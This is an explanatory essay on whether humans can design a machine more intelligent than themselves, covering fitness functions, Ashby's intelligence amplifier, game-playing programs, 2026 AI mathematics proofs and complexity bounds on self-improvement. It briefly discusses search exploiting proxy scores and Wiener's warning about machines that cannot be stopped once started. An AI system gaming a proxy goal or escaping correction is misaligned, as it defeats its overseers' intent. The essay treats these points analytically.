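# Can humans design a machine more intelligent than themselves? The argument from fixed human intelligence and the missing fitness function

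## What is the argument, and who has made it?

Intelligence here means the ability to reach goals across a wide range of problems. People have long built machines, such as calculators and chess programs, that outperform them at single tasks. Whether they can build one more intelligent than themselves is more disputed, and the answer may matter a great deal. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

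The reasoning starts from the assumption that the first such machine has already been built. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) quotes Good's passage and objects that predictions of this kind often assume humans are intelligent enough to design the machine that starts the process. Some sceptics go further and say that humans are not. Their case appears mostly on mailing lists, blogs and forums, and no single author states all of it. Reconstructed as numbered premises, it runs as follows.

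1. People can make a machine in one of two ways: by understanding its design, or by searching among many candidates and keeping what works.
2. Designers cannot understand a mind better than their own, and humans are not getting smarter.
3. A search needs a fitness function, meaning a rule that scores candidates so that the search can keep the better ones.
4. Nobody can write a fitness function for intelligence above the human level.

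So humans cannot make a machine more intelligent than themselves.

If all four premises hold, the conclusion follows. Premise 2 rules out building the machine through understanding, and premises 3 and 4 rule out building it through search. A critic therefore needs to show only that one of these routes could work. The clause about humans not getting smarter matters less than its prominence suggests. It rules out smarter descendants building what we cannot, but it does not establish what people of present intelligence can build.

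### Searching without understanding

Suppose a programmer wants a program that steers a small robot out of mazes but doesn't know how to write one. The programmer generates a hundred programs at random, runs each in the same five mazes and counts the steps to the exit. That count is the fitness function. The programmer then keeps only the ten programs with the fewest steps, which is called selection. The next round starts with slightly altered copies of those ten. After enough rounds, the surviving programs may steer well, though the programmer may still not know how they do it. In Scientific American's *What an Artificial Intelligence Researcher Fears about AI*, a researcher describes using this method to breed digital creatures that can navigate simple spaces or remember a couple of bits, in the hope of eventually reaching human-level intelligence.

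The programmer wanted skill at mazes in general, but the score covers only five. That score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what one really wants, and a program that has merely stored the right turns for those five mazes will get a perfect score. A developer of "seed AI", a starting program meant to improve itself, had the same problem on a larger scale. In the blog post *optimal iq test* (2007), the developer calls a good fitness test the hardest part of the project. The test has to run fast, so it samples only the first moments of a candidate's performance, which must stay good for many thousand times longer. It also tends to reward candidates that specialise in the few cases it contains.

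Now suppose one of the maze programs takes over part of the programmer's job. It finds a better way to alter the copies, the improved search yields a better program, and that program improves the search again. This is called recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps build a better system, which then does the same. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes it as AI helping with its own research and development, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that the loop need not consist of one AI rewriting itself, since people, AI agents and automated evaluators can share the work. Researchers at METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that some writers apply the term to any feedback from AI capabilities to AI improvement, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential or fully autonomous growth. The researchers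 stopped using it as a technical term.

### The missing test

The definition matters because the best statement of premise 4 came from a search for recursive self-improvement in a very strict sense. On 15 June 2008, Matt Mahoney, a programmer who worked on data compression, posted *Is there a model for RSI?* to SL4, a mailing list about superhuman intelligence and its consequences. Mahoney (2008) asked whether anyone knew of a simulated environment in which agents make themselves more intelligent. He ruled out simulations that give the agents information on how to improve. He also ruled out genetic algorithms, in which agents change at random and a fitness function "not of the agent's choosing" selects among them. This second exclusion would also cover the maze programs, because the programmer chose the score and the programs do not evaluate anything.

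The exclusion makes sense for the question he was asking, because once Good's machine is more intelligent than everyone else, no wiser party can judge its successors. *A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008) quotes a message of 16 September in which Mahoney said that the agents making the improvement must know the goal, how to compute it, and how to test themselves or their offspring for progress towards it. He was inclined to count books on how to write books, and the computer-aided design of faster computers. He would not count machine learning, human education, evolution, the development of language and culture, or economic growth. In education, for instance, the teacher has different goals from the student.

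These exclusions cover most of the processes by which anything has ever become more capable. A reader can agree with Mahoney that nobody has produced recursive self-improvement in his sense and still expect people to build a smarter machine by one of the means he excluded.

His June post gave reasons on both sides. In favour, he noted that people improve themselves through schooling and practice (though he doubted that this counted), and that computers would match the brain's processing power within a few decades, after which upgrading the hardware should be enough to make a machine more intelligent. He also said that evolution specified the human brain with about 10<sup>7</sup> bits of genetic information, while the brain can learn about 10<sup>9</sup> bits. Since the genetic information is about a hundredth of what one person can learn, Mahoney inferred that nothing in our cognitive limits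 stops us from understanding our own code. This weakens premise 2 but does not refute it, because a short description can be very hard to follow, and understanding one's own mind does not amount to understanding a better one.

Against recursive self-improvement he listed four points:

- A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity. (Peter de Blanc denied this on the same list a week later, in a message that McCabe (2008), in *Is there a model for RSI?*, quotes.)
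- An agent that could reliably produce or test a more intelligent agent would already be that smart.
- Nobody knows how to test for IQs above 200.
- He knew of no non-evolutionary model of the process in humans, animals, machines or software.

Premise 4 comes from the middle two. The phrase "produce or test" combines two different abilities, making something and recognising it, and Mahoney gave no argument for joining them. Five days later he himself proposed tests that are hard to pass and easy to mark, though none satisfied him.

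He put the premise most plainly that September, on a mailing list about artificial general intelligence. Another member had proposed measuring a system's efficiency as its output minus the resources it used, divided by those resources, and basing a measure of intelligence on that. Mahoney (2008) answered with a one-line program that prints the word "paperclip" forever. It scores highly on the formula because it produces a lot of output with almost no resources. To repair the formula, one would have to say which outputs are useful. He wrote that we cannot do this above our own level of intelligence, and have to rely on tests by systems more complex than a single human brain. He knew of two such systems, the economy, which measures intelligence in dollars, and evolution, which measures it in descendants.

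This is a large concession, because if the economy can show that a machine is doing better than any one person could, then a test exists for intelligence above the individual human level. Premise 4 could then hold only for intelligence above that of humanity as a whole. Mahoney also did not conclude that greater intelligence was out of reach. He wrote in the same message that if recursive self-improvement is impossible, intelligence "will be a strictly evolutionary process". The four-premise argument has a stronger conclusion than anything he asserted.

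Other writers give different reasons for the missing test. The forum post *A System For Evolving Increasingly General Artificial Intelligence From Current Technologies* says engineers cannot build a system that can assess its own performance, and traces this to Alfred Tarski's 1930s proof that a language cannot contain a correct definition of its own truth. A critic quoted in Mind Matters (2020) relies on Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure loses its information once it becomes a target. The critic concludes that optimising for an objective function can never yield fundamental insights, and that humans are the only known source of them. This claim is much broader than premise 4 because it would rule out every search guided by a score, including searches for abilities well below the human level.

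A modern version of this worry appears in the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), which says that every kind of self-improvement method in the literature depends on the reliability of its improvement signal, whether that signal comes from a proof checker, from running the code or from a model trained to assign scores. A system in the University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) shows that current work comes close to meeting Mahoney's demand but does not meet it. An agent edits its own code into variants, which form a family tree. Each variant is scored on how well its whole line of descendants performs, so an edit that helps only later can survive. But the evaluator that does the scoring is frozen, so by Mahoney's definition the system is still equivalent to the maze example, with a much cleverer way of altering the copies.

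### The limits of the designer

Premise 2 rests on an older intuition, that makers cannot put more into a thing than they have themselves. The writer Kevin Kelly examines it in *The Paradox of Up-Creation*, an essay on his blog, The Technium. Puppets do not breathe and statues do not reproduce, so it feels natural that a creation should be less than its creator. If we are to make intelligences greater than our own, where would the extra intelligence come from? Kelly admits that practice often contradicts the intuition. Children outdo their parents, and any school calculator is better at arithmetic than the people who use it. His main example is evolution, "a very dumb process" guided only by whether organisms live or die, which nevertheless produced minds. He calls this up-creation. He sets aside the rival explanation, that some greater intelligence was present in the universe all along and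 leaks out into its creatures, because it does not help anyone trying to program a computer.

Kelly argues that up-creation happens, but he doubts that humans can do it. He thinks a mind must pass some threshold before it can create a better mind. A frog has not passed it, and a chimpanzee probably has not either. We assume that the human mind, taken collectively, has passed it, and we do so "with much hubris and without any proof". Being able to imagine a greater mind does not mean being able to build one, and a livelier imagination may be all that separates us from the chimpanzee in this respect.

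The frog example makes it plausible that a threshold exists, but it doesn't show which side of it we are on. Evolution, Kelly's own main case, had no intelligence and still produced minds, so a threshold can apply only to makers who work by thinking the design through. His reading of the record is weaker still. He calls the evidence for human up-creation "negative and bleak" and allows one hopeful sign, IBM's Deep Blue defeating the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He then discounts it because Kasparov had mistaken one of the machine's moves for a human's. But Kelly had just set the standard that the program must play better chess than the champion and its own programmers, and Deep Blue met that standard regardless of how its moves looked.

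Others emphasise that human intelligence stays fixed. The forum post *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* asks how we know that any level of intelligence can handle its own complexity, and remarks that many people cannot handle the complexity of a worm's brain. Forum commenters make the same point by saying that a mechanic may understand a car completely and still be unable to build a fundamentally better one. Walsh observes that raising one's IQ is about as slow and painful today as it was a century ago. He also reports that average scores have risen over that century (the "Flynn effect"), if one removes the rescaling that hides the change. The claim that humans are not getting smarter is therefore at least doubtful as a claim about test scores. Sceptics can still say that the rise is far too slow to matter, which weakens their argument only a little.

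One version of the argument is that very clever people do not make themselves cleverer, so there is no reason to expect a machine to do so. A reader commenting at Econlib (2013), an economics site, replied that high-IQ people have no effective means of modifying their own brains, whereas a machine with access to its source code can effectively modify itself. That is a fair answer about what the machine could do once it existed, but it leaves open whether people could build it.

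An earlier version of the intuition about makers comes from the logician Kurt Gödel. Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, cites his remark that a creator "necessarily knows all the properties of his creatures", since they have only those he gave them. Yang (2026), in *Continually self-improving AI*, uses an example from physics to suggest that a creation can be right where its creator is wrong, and offers it as an analogy, not a proof. Albert Einstein published the equations of general relativity in 1915, and in 1917 found that they did not allow a static universe containing matter, so he added a term to allow one. Edwin Hubble's observations of 1929 showed the universe expanding, as the original equations had implied. The example undermines Gödel's remark, since Einstein knew every symbol in the equations and still resisted what followed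 from them. It is a weaker analogy for a smarter machine, because people had to work out the consequences.

### Four questions inside the argument

Much of the disagreement comes from people using the same words for different questions. "Smarter than humans" is ambiguous, because a machine might surpass every individual and still achieve less than thousands of people working together. Good's definition requires only that it surpass individuals. The question also changes with the number of designers. Alexander proves, for idealised machines that only list truths, that a machine which knows another's code and knows that the other asserts only truths must rank higher than the other on his scale of intelligence. A lone designer would seem to have this knowledge of the machine they design. But if two designers each write half the code and keep their half secret from the other, neither knows the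 whole, and the proof no longer rules out a machine more intelligent than both of them.

Which premises matter depends on whether the makers work by understanding or by search. The forum post *Considering Counterarguments on the Singularity* responds to the claim that people cannot model human intelligence because they lack the mathematics of complex systems. It points out that developers already build larger and more powerful AI models without understanding how they work. If search can produce a machine more intelligent than its makers, premise 2 may be entirely true and make no difference. In a small example from Yang, language models proposed changes to a training method, a program ran the proposals, and the results guided the next round. The best recipe raised a small model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 48% to 69%. Yang acknowledges that quantity was making up for quality,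 and people had supplied the accuracy score used to measure the results.

Premise 4 is strongest when applied to general intelligence rather than a single skill. The fitness function for chess is trivial, since it only has to check who wins, but a score for general intelligence has to cover problems that nobody has thought to list. Success at single skills also does not simply add up to general intelligence. *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* grants that specialised programs outperform people in their own fields, but denies that this means anyone can combine them into a coherent agent.

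The last question is whether machines smarter than their makers would lead to unlimited growth in intelligence. Walsh treats this separately from whether people can build such machines at all. In 2016 he expected superhuman machines within 30 or 40 years but argued at length against runaway improvement, adding that people might have to program much of the superhuman ability "painfully ourselves". Kelly treats the two as one question. In his essay, either the human mind lacks some ingredient and cannot produce a better one, or it has crossed the threshold and every possible mind lies within reach, each creating the next. He leaves out the case where people build a machine more intelligent than themselves but the progress stops there.

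## Can a machine outperform the person who designed it?

Premise 2 holds that designers cannot understand any mind better than their own. This rules out a smarter machine only if a machine can do no more than its designer understood while making it. W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), challenged that assumption in *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?* (1952), when computers could barely play chess. He used the game to ask whether a machine can show more "design" than its designer put into it.

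A machine might beat its designer through speed alone, by applying the designer's rules for judging a position to far more positions than the designer could examine. Ashby set this case aside because the machine would still be using the designer's criteria, and he wanted to know whether it could arrive at better ones. The editor's introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter of Ashby's collected papers, links the question to the Argument from Design, an argument for the existence of God that relies on the supposedly self-evident truth that no machine can contain more design than its maker supplied.

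Ashby's answer was that better criteria can come from the machine's own experience. The designer builds a machine that varies how it plays chess and keeps the variations that win, and the results of the games carry information about chess that the designer never had. The editor concludes that the true designer of such a machine is the person who built it together with the environment that sends it information. Letting the environment do part of the work is one way for people to make a smarter machine, which the sceptics' argument concludes they cannot do at all. This holds even if, as a sceptic might reply, the person has not outdone themselves because the environment helped.

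### Amplifying selection

Four years later, in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) extended the argument from chess to problems in general. He accepted the sceptics' point that intelligence tests find few people with IQs over 150 and none over 200. He compared our position to that of the Romans, who might have tried to solve engineering problems by breeding stronger slaves. The real gain in power came instead from the steam engine, which lets one person with a shovel direct the energy stored in coal.

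Ashby argued that selection is the scarce part of thinking, because ideas are easy to produce. A doodling child might write cos²x + sin²x = 1 by chance. That equation has 13 symbols, and if each could be any of 50 signs, singling it out from all the other strings of that length takes about 73 yes-or-no choices. Ashby calculated that if the left and right turns of the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air are read as binary digits, the equation appears more than 100,000 times a second. The child is not a mathematician, because the child writes false equations just as readily, and with training becomes "not more but less productive".

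Ashby then took up the objection that a machine can select only what its designer made it select. He compared it to a medieval engineer's claim that no machine can do more work than a man puts into it. The engineer is right that energy is conserved, but a stoker's small effort still releases the much larger energy of the coal. Selection can also work in two stages. A gardener picks one sieve, and the sieve then separates all the stones from the soil. Ashby also imagined choosing Green over Brown, the only other plumber he knew, a selection of one bit, which is the information in a single yes-or-no answer. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 others in the telephone directory, a selection of 15.6 bits.

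This is a generous measure of intelligence. The secretary needs no insight, because the directory lists the names in order, and a sieve selects a great deal with no intelligence. Ashby did show that the amount of selection a designer does not limit how much a machine can do. Whether the machine selects well depends on the criterion, which the designer still has to supply. Krippendorff's short definition in *Intelligence Amplification*, based on Ashby, makes this explicit. One system generates alternatives and another selects among them by an externally specified criterion, so the designer need not know what the alternatives are.

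Ashby built a small machine on this principle, the homeostat. It had four connected boxes, each with a needle that the machine was meant to keep near the centre. When something disturbed the needles, the machine changed its settings, using a table of random numbers that allowed about 300,000 combinations, until the needles settled near the centre. Ashby had not worked out which combinations would succeed. He also proposed a machine that would use the same method to search for a way of organising society with fewer than 100,000 people unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and a minimum family income above £500 a year. These criteria look much less safe than the one for the needles, because a society could meet all three in ways that nobody wants. The list is a proxy for what people want, and a powerful search would exploit whatever the list leaves out.

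### How much can selection add?

Chess shows how much a designer can gain from a criterion alone. Suppose a designer can tell whether a chess program has won or lost but knows nothing else about good play. The designer searches like the maze programmer, but makes 1,000 random variants each round and keeps only the one with the best results. Picking one item out of 1,000 takes log<sub>2</sub>(1,000) bits, or about 10, because ten yes-or-no answers, each halving the candidates, are enough to identify one. Each round therefore supplies at most about 10 bits of selection, and 20 rounds supply at most about 200. Specifying 200 bits directly would mean picking one possibility out of roughly 10<sup>60</sup>. The designer specified none of those bits, and contributed only the starting program, the way of varying it and the rule that winning is good.

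That figure assumes that the results always reveal the best variant, but a weak program sometimes scores well by luck. The designer still picks one variant out of 1,000 each round, but the choice now depends partly on chance. If every variant is equally likely beforehand to be the best, and a mistaken choice is equally likely to fall on any of the other 999, the remaining information is as follows.

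| Chance of keeping the truly best variant | Useful bits per round | Useful bits in 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10.0 | 199 |
| 90% | 8.5 | 170 |
| 50% | 4.0 | 80 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 11 |
| 0.1% (pure luck) | 0 | 0 |

With realistic numbers, a weaker variant can easily outscore a better one by luck. Suppose 999 of the variants each have a 50% chance of winning a game against a fixed opponent, and one has a 55% chance. If each plays 100 games, the better variant will usually win about 55, but the luckiest of the other 999 will win about 66, so the designer will almost always keep the wrong one. If each plays 10,000 games, the better variant wins about 5,500 and the luckiest of the rest about 5,160, so the right choice is nearly certain, but one round takes ten million games. Noise therefore increases the number of games needed, but selection can still work as long as the better variant has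 a higher chance of winning.

The 200 bits measure how much selection has occurred, not skill. Some of them may fix details that don't affect play, and selection cannot find a good player if none of the variants can become one. Theorems about Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object, raise separate doubts because they limit what a program can produce without outside information.

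Search time is another worry, and Ashby gave it half his paper. If a solution has 1,000 components with 100 options each, there are 100<sup>1000</sup> combinations, far too many to try. But if each component can be tested separately, 100,000 trials are enough, and at one a second they take little more than a day. The 20 rounds above rely on a milder version of this. They examine only 20,000 variants and work because a slightly better program is a good starting point for one that is better still. Ashby thought that most natural problems have this kind of structure but that chess has less of it than most, since moving a rook by one square can abruptly change the value of a position. He therefore warned that chess may be a misleading test of a mechanical brain.

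### Checkers, chess and Go

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, put the idea into practice with a checkers program he developed in his spare time. It ran on an IBM 704 and looked at least three moves ahead, and further when pieces were about to be captured. It scored each position it reached using a weighted sum of several features of the board. It then worked backwards to the current move, assuming the opponent would always choose the reply that was worst for the machine. Samuel reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) that the program could learn, in 8 to 10 hours of play, to play better than the person who wrote it.

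Samuel had given the program the rules and a list of features that he thought might matter, though he knew the list was incomplete and partly redundant. The program had to learn how much each feature should count, and whether it should count for or against a position. It could play both sides of a game, which Samuel found especially useful early in learning, and he chose not to improve its play with standard openings. In another method, the program stored positions it had met along with their scores. When one of these turned up at the end of a three-move search, its score already reflected a search of three further moves, so the program was in effect searching six moves ahead.

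Samuel did fix the rule that having more pieces than the opponent is good. If he had reversed that rule, he wrote, the program would only have learned to play better and better "give-away" checkers, in which each side tries to lose its pieces. So the program came to play better than Samuel, but its goal came entirely from him.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) used this result to reject the common view that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. He reported that people who had played against the checkers programs found originality in their tactics and even in how they weighted their strategy, although the programs were clumsy at finishing off a won game. He also warned that if we cannot intervene in a fast machine once it has started, we had better be sure that its purpose is the one we really want.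 This warning applies to Ashby's three conditions for society.

A program doesn't have to play very well to beat its programmer if the programmer is an ordinary player. The learning method that adjusted the weights produced what Samuel called "better-than-average" play. Eight years after the first paper, Samuel described large improvements in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II-Recent Progress*, but conceded that the program still could not outplay checkers masters.

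Deep Blue met a much higher standard in 1997, when it beat Kasparov 3½ to 2½. Its method was closer to the one Ashby had set aside. IBM's engineers, with help from grandmasters, wrote and tuned most of its criteria for judging positions, and special-purpose chips let it examine about 200 million positions a second. The machine outplayed its designers, but its win is little evidence about whether a machine can acquire better criteria than theirs. Yudkowsky and Rogstad note in *Deep Blue* that modern programs play much better with much less computing power, so superhuman chess does not require enormous speed, despite the impression the match left.

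AlphaGo Zero, which the company DeepMind described in *Nature* in October 2017, is the clearest answer to Ashby's question. It played Go, a board game with far more possible positions than chess. An earlier version, AlphaGo, had learned partly from records of human games and had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one in March 2016. AlphaGo Zero started with the rules and random play. Its neural network suggested moves for each position and estimated who would win. A search used those suggestions to explore how the game might continue, and usually found better moves than the network had suggested. After each batch of games AlphaGo Zero played against itself, DeepMind's training procedure adjusted the network to match the search results and the actual winners more closely. The improved network then guided a stronger search, and the cycle repeated.

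After training for three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. Its designers had supplied the rules, the form of the network and the learning procedure, but no guidance on how to play well. This is the 1,000-variant example with a much more efficient way of making changes, and the score was again based on who won. Such a score still works beyond the human level, as do rating systems based on game results.

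### Knowing that a move is good without knowing the move

In *Building Something Smarter*, a blog post of 2 November 2008, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky explained why it is not paradoxical for a machine to outperform its designer. If you write a chess program by storing the move you consider best in every position, it will play no better than you do, because it contains only your moves. To get better play, you have to program a search for winning moves, and then you can no longer predict exactly which moves it will make. You still know that the program is searching for moves that lead to checkmate, because you wrote down the rules and the goal. A reader objected that a designer can have at most a very good idea that the program will succeed. That is correct, and it is why developers test their programs, but it does not make the success paradoxical.

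Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* gives a general version, named after the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge. In any domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. If you could predict Deep Blue's moves, you could play at least as well yourself. But the stronger the program, the surer you can be that it will win, even as its next move gets harder to guess. Anyone who approves the design of a smarter machine therefore has to do so without knowing exactly what it will do. That ignorance is a normal result of building such a machine, rather than a barrier to building it as Premise 2 assumes.

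A reader commenting on the Arbital page reasonably objected that a person could work through all of Deep Blue's calculations on paper and so predict its moves exactly, which would make the machine faster than us but no better at chess. The reader also pointed out that AlphaGo needed more practice games than a human could play in a lifetime. The first point matters little in practice. Deep Blue could examine some 36 billion positions in three minutes, and a person checking one position a second without a break would need more than 1,100 years to do the same, which is too slow to help anyone reach a goal. The second point matters more. Go programs can easily generate millions of practice games, but many real problems offer few examples and slow results, and a machine that learns inefficiently may do worse than a person on those problems.

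### Mathematics in 2026

The usual reply to these cases is that games are narrow. Samuel chose checkers partly because its rules and goal are definite, and he remarked that many economically important problems lack definite rules. A sceptic can accept that machines outplay their designers at checkers, chess and Go but argue that discovery is different, because it requires deciding which ideas are relevant. In 2026 AI systems began to solve well-known open problems in mathematics, which challenges that reply much more than success at games does.

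The first of these problems dates from 1946, when the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős carefully rescaled the grid to get *n*<sup>1 + *C*/log log *n*</sup>, where *C* is a constant. This exponent falls towards 1 as *n* grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved this. For infinitely many values of *n*, some arrangement has at least *n*<sup>1 + δ</sup> pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. At that value, the guaranteed number of pairs per point grows about fivefold each time the number of points grows by a factor of 10<sup>50</sup>. This growth is slow, but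 the conjecture had ruled out its continuing at a fixed rate.

Erdős's grid consists of the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *bi* where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. He let more and more primes contribute to the distances within this one number system, whereas the model fixed the primes and used an infinite sequence of ever larger number systems. Each of these forms a regular lattice in a space made up of many planes, and the lattice contains a huge number of steps whose length is exactly 1 in every plane. Projecting the lattice points in a bounded region onto a single plane turns each such step between them into a pair of points one unit apart.

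According to OpenAI, the model was a general-purpose one, not specially trained for mathematics or this problem, and staff were testing it on a collection of Erdős's problems. Nine outside mathematicians checked the argument and published a shorter version of the proof with comments. Alon, Bloom and colleagues say in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* that the model produced the mathematics in one attempt, and that people then used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to improve the presentation. The original proof was valid, but the mathematicians made it simpler and more general. For example, the model had used many primes, and Sawin saw that one was enough. The model also relied on existing human work, including a theorem from the 1960s showing that suitable sequences of number systems exist.

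These mathematicians disagreed about how much the result proves. Noga Alon wrote that the AI had done what many excellent researchers had tried and failed to do. Melanie Matchett Wood thought that the nine of them would have found a counterexample if someone had assembled them a month earlier to look for one. She added that a single success does not show how often AI systems have claimed proofs that turned out to be wrong. Most people who worked on the problem had believed Erdős and tried to prove him right. Sawin explained that moving to any one larger number system gives no better result than the original grid, so mathematicians had no intermediate result to suggest trying an infinite sequence of them. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* likewise says that few people would follow such a tedious path without a hint that it would succeed.

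Even on Wood's view, the case counts against premise 2, which concerns what designers understand. OpenAI's engineers did not need to understand how to disprove the conjecture to build something that could. Her point does limit the conclusion, since a proof that a well-chosen group of humans could have found in a month does not show more intelligence than humanity has as a whole.

Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, proposed judging how hard such a proof is by the length of the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. Here the first hint would be to look for a counterexample and the second to generalise the best known construction. Gowers guessed that the full list would be fairly short. He admitted he was relieved that the model had found a counterexample, because one could imagine a computer finding one by trying many things and getting lucky. But he did not expect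 the relief to last, and predicted that AI systems would soon solve many problems that nobody could dismiss as easier than they had looked.

Less than four months later, on 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move and are used to design aircraft and forecast the weather. Since 1934 mathematicians had wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must stay smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that it can. In the paper's example, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth outside force acts on it. Its total energy stays finite, but it forms a vortex that stretches and shrinks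 while spinning ever faster. The official statement of the problem allowed either a proof that solutions always stay smooth or an example like this one.

About 10,000 AI agents, all running on one internal model, found the proof in about 88 hours. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, spent 17 more hours translating it into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, people then only have to confirm that the statement in Lean means the same as the statement mathematicians set out to prove. That is far easier than checking a long proof by hand. Even if a machine's reasoning is unreadable, that no longer makes it much harder to decide whether the reasoning is correct.

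People steered this search more than they had the first. OpenAI staff assigned some groups of agents to prove that solutions stay smooth and others to look for a blowup. After about 100 agents had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, staff moved agents from other Millennium problems to this one and gave them that solution to build on. They also used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. Like the designer in the 1,000-variant example, OpenAI's researchers chose targets and moved information around, but they used much more judgement.

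The main idea also came from humans. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a way to build a blowup from an infinite series of smooth layers. But when they combined the layers, the outside force stopped being smooth, so their result did not meet the prize problem's requirements. The AI agents overcame that obstacle. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that the two mathematicians are the heroes of the story.

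Credit is also disputed. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic had been working on closely related problems using several AI models, including OpenAI's. Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI had benefited from this work. OpenAI replied that its researchers and agents had not seen any of the work before its release, but that it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

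Regardless of how that dispute ends, the agents took a step that specialists had been looking for and that OpenAI's staff did not know how to take. They used inherited ideas, but so does every human mathematician, and students can still surpass their teachers. Since the solution is again a construction, it does not by itself settle Gowers's doubt about whether AI systems can produce deep new theory. It does make the objection about games hard to sustain in its original form, because no one could have given the agents a list of relevant ideas in advance, as Samuel gave his program a list of features. But mathematics, like checkers, has a dependable way to tell success from failure, and nobody has one for many of the goals that people care about.

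## Does mathematics forbid a program from producing something smarter than itself?

A program cannot output anything much more complex than itself, but complexity in this theorem means the length of the shortest description, which has little to do with intelligence. AlphaGo Zero, for example, started with little more than the rules of Go and became better than any human player. Mahoney put the theorem first among his arguments against recursive self-improvement, stating it in one line without a proof. His version is correct except that it leaves out a small allowance for the output to be more complex than the program.

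### The bound

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string *x*, written K(*x*), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs *x* and then stops. A million zeros have very low complexity, because a one-line program prints them. The results of a million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits, because no program much shorter than the list will reproduce it. The exact value depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes it by at most a constant that does not depend on *x* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, 2026). That constant is the length of a translator, a program in one language that runs programs written in the other.

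Now suppose that a program *p*, given no input, outputs *x*. Then *p* is one of the programs that output *x*, and the shortest of them cannot be longer than *p*. If *p* is in a different language, a translator has to be added. So

K(*x*) ≤ |*p*| + *c*,

where |*p*| is the length of *p* and *c* is a constant.

A program is a string, so *x* can be a successor program *q*. If *p* is longer than necessary, a short routine can rebuild it from its shortest description, run it and print *q*. Therefore K(*q*) ≤ K(*p*) + *c*, which is Mahoney's claim with the missing constant added.

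The constants do not add up over many generations, because describing the program of generation *n* takes only the first program, an instruction to keep running each program to get the next, and the number *n*. Writing down *n* takes little more than log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits, so a million generations add only about 30 bits and a constant.

Mahoney proved a result of this kind in a draft paper of September 2008, which the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy summarises in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*. In Mahoney's model, a goal is a function that gives every number a score, and a program's output is treated as a number. A program has the goal if its score keeps rising without limit as it gets more time. Roughly, one program improves on another if both have the same goal and the first scores higher in the same time. A self-improving program starts an infinite sequence in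 which each program outputs an improved successor. Mahoney showed that the complexity of the *n*th program grows no faster than log *n*, and Yampolskiy concludes that such a system could gain very little knowledge in practice.

But the model also shows that improvement has little to do with complexity. Suppose the goal is to print large numbers, and version *n* prints *n* times the number of steps it is given. On request, it also outputs version *n* + 1. The versions differ in one number, so their complexity hardly changes, yet the score goes up for ever. Mahoney described the program he had actually written as "rather trivial". In a message that Denis quotes, he conceded that his definitions did not distinguish self-improvement from any simple program that does better with more time.

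### Does greater intelligence need greater complexity?

The bound applies to a closed system, one that receives nothing from outside. To conclude that such a system cannot raise its own intelligence, a sceptic also has to assume that greater intelligence requires greater complexity. The best support for this assumption is a 2006 theorem by Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind.

Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* deals with programs that predict infinite sequences of 0s and 1s. A predictor takes any finite string of bits and guesses the next bit. It can learn a sequence if all its guesses are right from some point on, however many mistakes it makes first and however long each guess takes. Legg proved that if a predictor *p* can learn every computable sequence of complexity at most *n*, then K(*p*) > *n* − *c*, where the constant *c* depends on neither *n* nor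 *p*.

For any predictor, one can write a program that computes the predictor's next prediction and outputs the opposite. The predictor is wrong about the resulting sequence at every step, and the program is only slightly longer than the predictor. So every predictor fails on some sequence that is hardly more complex than itself. If *p* learns to predict every sequence of complexity up to *n*, the sequence it fails on must have complexity greater than *n*, so the complexity of *p* cannot be much less than *n*. Legg also showed that a predictor of complexity *n* plus a term of order log *n* can learn all the sequences up to complexity *n*.

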